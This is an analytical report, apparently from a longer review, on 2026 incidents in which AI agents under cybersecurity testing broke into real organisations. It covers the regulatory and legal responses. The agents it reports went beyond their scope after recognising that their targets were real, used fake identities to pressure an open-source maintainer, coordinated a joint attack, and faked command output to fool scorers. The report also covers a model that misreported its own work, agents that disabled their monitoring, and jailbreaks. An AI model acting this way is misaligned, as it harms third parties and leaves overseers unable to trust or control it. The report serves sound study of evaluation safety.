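OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a total of three real organisations. Irregular had supplied the test environment. Claude was told in its prompt that the environment had no internet connection, but it had one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

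In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

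Models from Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems during tests run by Irregular. Risky Business' *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reported the Meta case in August. Developers hire contractors partly to get more varied tests than they could build alone. But a weakness in one contractor's procedures can affect every developer that uses it.

### A test on the live internet

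AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. AISI has found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions.

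Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would do this in general, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

### How long it took to notice

AISI disclosed its incident on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. The table compares the three cases.

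| Tester | Attacks began | Who noticed first | Tester found out | Tester told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | April | Anthropic, in its review | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | AISI's security team | 28 July | 4 August |

All three testers publicly disclosed their incidents within about a week of discovering them, so most of the delay in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases came before they noticed. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident, and the two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed either. The attacks were easy to miss because they made up about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding an attack.

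AISI was the fastest to notice, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. But it had no monitoring on the test itself, and the alarm came from its general network monitoring, which picked up unusual data transfers.

### Faulty tests and bad choices

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is mostly fair, because Claude's task was to break into something and, according to the prompt, everything around it was simulated. Claude therefore had good reason at first to treat the real systems as part of the exercise.

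The explanation is less convincing for what the models did once they had evidence that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it found gave the year as 2026. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic hopes that newer models behave better, but acknowledges that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

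OpenAI's agents had less excuse, because their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw, and agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. These totals understate how willing the agents were, because many of the 1,200 weren't active at the time. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

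That 90% isn't the rate for a typical agent either. The agents on the message board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and they had usually got there by looking for a way to cheat. There they also received requests from other agents, which they may have taken for instructions. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

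The test itself gave agents a reason to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into using the specified flaw. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A faulty problem in a mathematics benchmark only distorts a score, but in a hacking test it can push a persistent agent to look for a solution elsewhere. AISI had a similar problem, because some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe there was no permitted solution. This can't be the whole explanation, though, as some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

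### What the planned tests had missed

ExploitGym tests what an agent can do alone, but in the attack, agents worked together. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, assigned one another work and shared what they discovered. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, think even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have done some of this by itself. A developer that tests agents only one at a time could therefore underestimate what a group of them can do.

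The agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contain faked command output. The trials were small, and the forgeries targeted the automated scorer, not people. But evaluators use transcripts to catch cheating, and the investigators can't rule out that they missed more sophisticated forgeries.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick a scorer. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they wanted to find out how it worked. The early explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in late July, was that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging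 Face's datasets.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. In its summary, OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident, but it also acknowledges that most of the agents already had the correct flag, which fits the investigators' explanation better.

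The investigation is best treated as preliminary. The investigators had six days on site, of which OpenAI had originally allowed only two. OpenAI limited them to a set list of questions, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. The AI agents that did much of their analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The number of messages is therefore more certain than the explanation of the agents' motives, which depends on interpreting their reasoning.

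The investigators also disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

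None of this shows how often the public versions of these models would do the same. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the harness and instructions ChatGPT normally uses could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. That is reassuring about the models customers use, but less so about models that run inside the company without that harness and those instructions.

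### Sealing off the tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. Hacking tests have since resumed, and AISI published its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. In its August report, AISI had promised to make its evaluations more secure with live monitoring that could block an agent's actions, tighter network controls, and checks that every task has a permitted solution. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the work that remained. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

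OpenAI is building more isolated test environments, so that a break-in at one service doesn't by itself open a route to the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in every test that involves tools. After an alarm of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

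OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it made this calculation after studying the attack, so the monitor might do worse on an unfamiliar one. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff let the test continue. The 30-minute rule is meant to prevent that mistake. Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve, since Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding deliberate mistakes from OpenAI's monitor.

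Clearer instructions are an easier safeguard. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits. Testers should give clear instructions, but they can't rely on them. ExploitGym's rules were clear, and rewording the instructions didn't fully stop Astra's attacks in AISI's simulation.

Sealing off a test makes it less realistic. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so an agent that can't may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill, and the tester will underestimate it. Testers can partly make up for this by putting tools and documents inside the sealed network or by allowing access to a few approved sites. That takes more work and will always leave something out, but protecting people who never agreed to take part is worth the extra work and lost realism.

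The loss is greater for propensity tests. AISI hadn't planned to test whether Mythos 5 would deceive a software maintainer, and found out because the agent could reach a real one. Its later simulated test of Astra revealed similar behaviour, so a simulation can work once testers know what to look for. But a sealed test can't reveal behaviour that depends on something its designers didn't think to include. Records of how a developer's own staff use a model can fill part of this gap, because the model is doing real work and there are fewer signs of a test.

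## How are the findings used?

An evaluation changes an outcome if a different result would have led someone to act differently. This is easiest to see when a company cancels or restricts a release and cites a test result as the reason. It is harder to see when a company publishes a worrying result and releases the model anyway, because outsiders can't tell whether it made changes in private or would have gone ahead whatever the result.

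| Finding in 2026 | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | OpenAI | Only a few testers got its advanced hacking abilities at first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its instructions | OpenAI | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Universal jailbreaks worked on GPT-5.6 | AISI | OpenAI blocked the reported attacks before release |
| A narrower jailbreak worked on Claude Fable 5 | Amazon researchers | The US government restricted the model for 18 days |
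| Astra attacked simulated software projects unasked | AISI | AISI published the result 25 days after the release began |
| Four chatbots helped plan attacks | GAO | A senator promised hearings |

### Releases that tests narrowed or stopped

The Critical verdict limited what most customers could do with Astra. The version that went on general release in September 2026 refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to admit more defenders later through the Daybreak Blue programme. It also trained the model to better resist jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

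OpenAI probably lost less from these restrictions than it would have from a full delay. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and selected partners could still use the full abilities. But OpenAI gave up some sales and convenience, at least for a while, because of a test result.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

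The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles. A capability benchmark would have recorded only the improvement, so the cancellation is a good example of a propensity test changing a decision. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. The company cancelled the product but planned to keep refining the underlying model, and AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

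OpenAI's pauses in training, by contrast, followed actual misbehaviour rather than a score on a planned test. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, after another agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, it paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. The two pauses show that OpenAI will stop work after an accident, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop because a test predicted one.

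The accident led to a new test. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident, but Astra made other unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation, so its zero rate applies only to a fairly specific kind of target.

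### Weaknesses fixed before release

Outside evaluators have had their clearest influence on safeguards. Penligent, a vendor of security-testing software, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 came out, some within hours. According to Penligent's summary of the system card, OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them before release. AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks.

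This outside finding changed a product before the public could use it. The fix didn't settle whether the product was safe enough, and OpenAI released the model knowing that AISI expected more jailbreaks. According to the card, OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests each jailbreak as people report it. FAR.AI's failure to find a low-effort universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol is reassuring about casual attackers, but not about specialists like AISI's.

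Evaluators can't always check whether a developer's fix works. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the previous model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

In an earlier and more thorough collaboration, which began in May 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off individual protections so that AISI could test the others. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to product changes and others to further training of the filters. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many alarms that a real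 attacker would probably have lost their account.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 during this work and doesn't date each fix, so some fixes may have come after release. The American center found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent by attacking the released product, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Government testers also got past Anthropic's filters by splitting harmful text into innocent-looking fragments, and Anthropic used the finding to improve the filters.

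Developers have an obvious reason to fix the weaknesses that evaluators find, since a fix is usually much less burdensome than a delay and an attacker could discover the same weakness later. They have no such easy remedy when evaluators find that a model is too capable.

### A government ban over one jailbreak

On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models because of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

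The order gave no details of the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, after which the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the investigation by Anthropic and the government then compared these results with those of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

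The public evidence for this comes largely from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the finding, and the government may have had other concerns. But if the comparison is right, the ban improved security very little, because an attacker could have got the same help from another model. A comparison with other models should have come before the ban, and would have taken far less time than the ban lasted.

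Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic said researchers from the American center had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would return the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations at first.

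One evaluation helped cause the ban and others helped end it, though the struggle among the president's advisers that Transformer described probably mattered more. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private organisations, but the two sides don't seem to have agreed in advance what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could prevent a repeat if governments accept it.

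The government influenced OpenAI's plans in the same month. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities for officials and, at their request, released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes this as a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. The effect was similar because most customers had to wait in both cases.

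### Thresholds that moved

A test result has no automatic consequence if the company has removed the threshold it would have crossed. This has happened with self-replication.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy included this ability among the signs that a model needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that trigger with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities in general. A model that reaches the checkpoint gets more testing, but doesn't automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that such autonomy is more a warning sign than a danger in itself, and it made the automation of AI research a threshold instead.

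OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025, when it moved self-replication to a list of "research categories", which it studies but doesn't use to decide on releases. To be used in those decisions, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI judged that self-replication didn't yet meet all these conditions.

Both decisions have some justification. A closed model can't copy itself without first stealing its own weights, so good security at the developer already reduces the risk. A model that can copy itself also does little harm unless it has a reason to or someone tells it to. But Palisade and AISI have both since measured steep rises in models' success at replication, which makes "not yet measurable" a weaker reason than it was in 2025. Under the current frameworks, even a perfect score on a replication test wouldn't require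 either company to do anything.

Anthropic has also weakened its commitments for models that cross a threshold. It used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

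This is a real problem, and it is why one company's promise is a poor substitute for a rule that covers them all. But the change makes Anthropic's response to a dangerous result depend on its competitors' progress, which has no bearing on how dangerous its own model is. The leading developers are also close enough to each other that the condition for pausing may rarely be met. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with the new policy, since a joint slowdown would remove the competitive objection, but it doesn't restore the old commitment.

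### What the law requires

The European Union has the most demanding requirements for outside evaluation. Under the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test its most powerful models, in addition to its own tests. The company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also do so if it looked for evaluators early and couldn't find any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

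The AI Office receives a report on the model, including the results, while the public may get only a summary. The company has committed to hold back, restrict or withdraw a model that poses an unacceptable risk until it has reduced that risk. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one developer could have to hold back a model that another could release with the same score. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules for these models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

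New York relies on the developers' own tests. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are for failing to report or making false statements, so a company does not break the law by getting an alarming test result and reporting it honestly.

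Illinois' SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is a good way to check whether a company follows its own procedures, such as responding to alarms. It is too infrequent to be the basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, since a developer can release two models within a month.

California has concentrated on who is qualified to evaluate AI models. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC traces the idea of verification organisations to a 2025 proposal by Fathom, in which the government would license private groups to test whether companies meet safety criteria. A licence that the state can withdraw would give evaluators a reason not to be lenient with the developers who pay them, but licensing evaluators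 does not in itself require developers to hire them.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the California bills, but OpenAI said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that Fathom helped draft, would bring verification organisations into federal law. In mid-November Congress was still debating regulation, including a proposal to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

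For now, the nearest thing to a national standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The one-page accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor's findings would face no penalty under it.

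ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four outside assessors. But OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators before it signed, so the accord may have confirmed the plan more than it caused it.

### Forecasts built on time horizons

Time horizons have influenced forecasts more than they have influenced releases. Forecasters take the latest horizon and extend the trend. Anthropic did this in *When AI builds itself*, predicting that, if the trend continues, AI systems could at some point in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project also uses time horizons in its forecasts, and in April 2026 it estimated that they were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

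A small calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose the best model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, and a three-month project takes a person 500 hours. The horizon then has to double

$$\log_2(500/16) \approx 5.0$$

times. At four months per doubling, it would reach three months of work around November 2027. At seven months, the average rate since 2019, it would take until early 2029.

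The choice of success rate matters almost as much. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If that gap stayed the same, a forecast would put 80% reliability almost 14 months later than 50% reliability at the faster doubling rate, and two years later at the slower one. The starting value is also uncertain.

Such forecasts are useful for deciding how soon to prepare, because even the slower version leaves only a few years. They are less useful for predicting when AI will do real research by itself, because METR's tasks are tidier than most research.

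### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

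The state claims that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a large number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and orders to change how the company works. If a court counted only one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order governing how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the fines.

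Much of California's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint adds that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed attacks on outsiders, and is higher than the number OpenAI had made public.

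OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

The case could make developers more reluctant to publish bad results. In September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it is unsure of their significance, but a company that expects its disclosures to be quoted in court may make fewer of them. On the other hand, part of California's claim is that OpenAI's public assurances didn't match what it knew, and a company that published its failures fully and promptly would be harder to sue on that ground. Reporting requirements such as New York's would also help, because companies covered by them can't choose to stay silent.

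### Congress and the chatbot test

GAO's covert test of four chatbots quickly prompted plans for a Senate hearing on AI risks. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress meets in January, has promised that the hearing will be one of the committee's first, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). She has also raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

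Hassan told reporters that the threat was "no longer theoretical". GAO was more careful, saying that the details in the plans weren't new and that many were available online, but that the chatbots had produced in hours what could otherwise have taken weeks or months. That time saving could matter a great deal, but it is only GAO's estimate. Congress could commission a controlled comparison to test this before it writes a law.

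Mandatory testing by itself might not have prevented the problem GAO found. All four companies already test their models before release, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks in it. A law would also have to specify how hard a model's safeguards must be to break, and who can delay a release if they fall short. Setting that standard is difficult, since Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. FAR.AI has estimated what a jailbreak costs, so a law could require a minimum cost, with a higher one for models that can do more damage.

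### Do evaluations bind anyone?

Critics quoted by CNBC compare the present system to letting drug companies sell medicines without a regulator's approval. On this view, evaluations can make things worse, because a system card and a list of outside testers make a release look as if someone has approved it. In most cases, nobody outside the company has approved it. SecureBio had four days to test Astra, and AISI can't block a launch.

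In 2026, OpenAI restricted one model and cancelled another after its own tests, and it repaired weaknesses that AISI reported, which suggests that evaluations are not only for show. These decisions cost money or took time, but they also made some business sense, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product and a hacking scandal would be expensive. The decision would be harder for a model that is very profitable and safe for its customers but dangerous mainly to other people. Astra comes closest to this case, and OpenAI released most of it within days of announcing the verdict.

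The critics are right that developers hold the power. Except where the American government intervened in June, the developer made each of these decisions and could legally have decided otherwise. Anthropic's change of policy in February shows that a company can also withdraw a commitment before it becomes burdensome to keep. The European rules are the main exception. A company that signed the code and then released a model that failed its own criteria would have to explain itself to the AI Office, which has had the power to fine it only since August.
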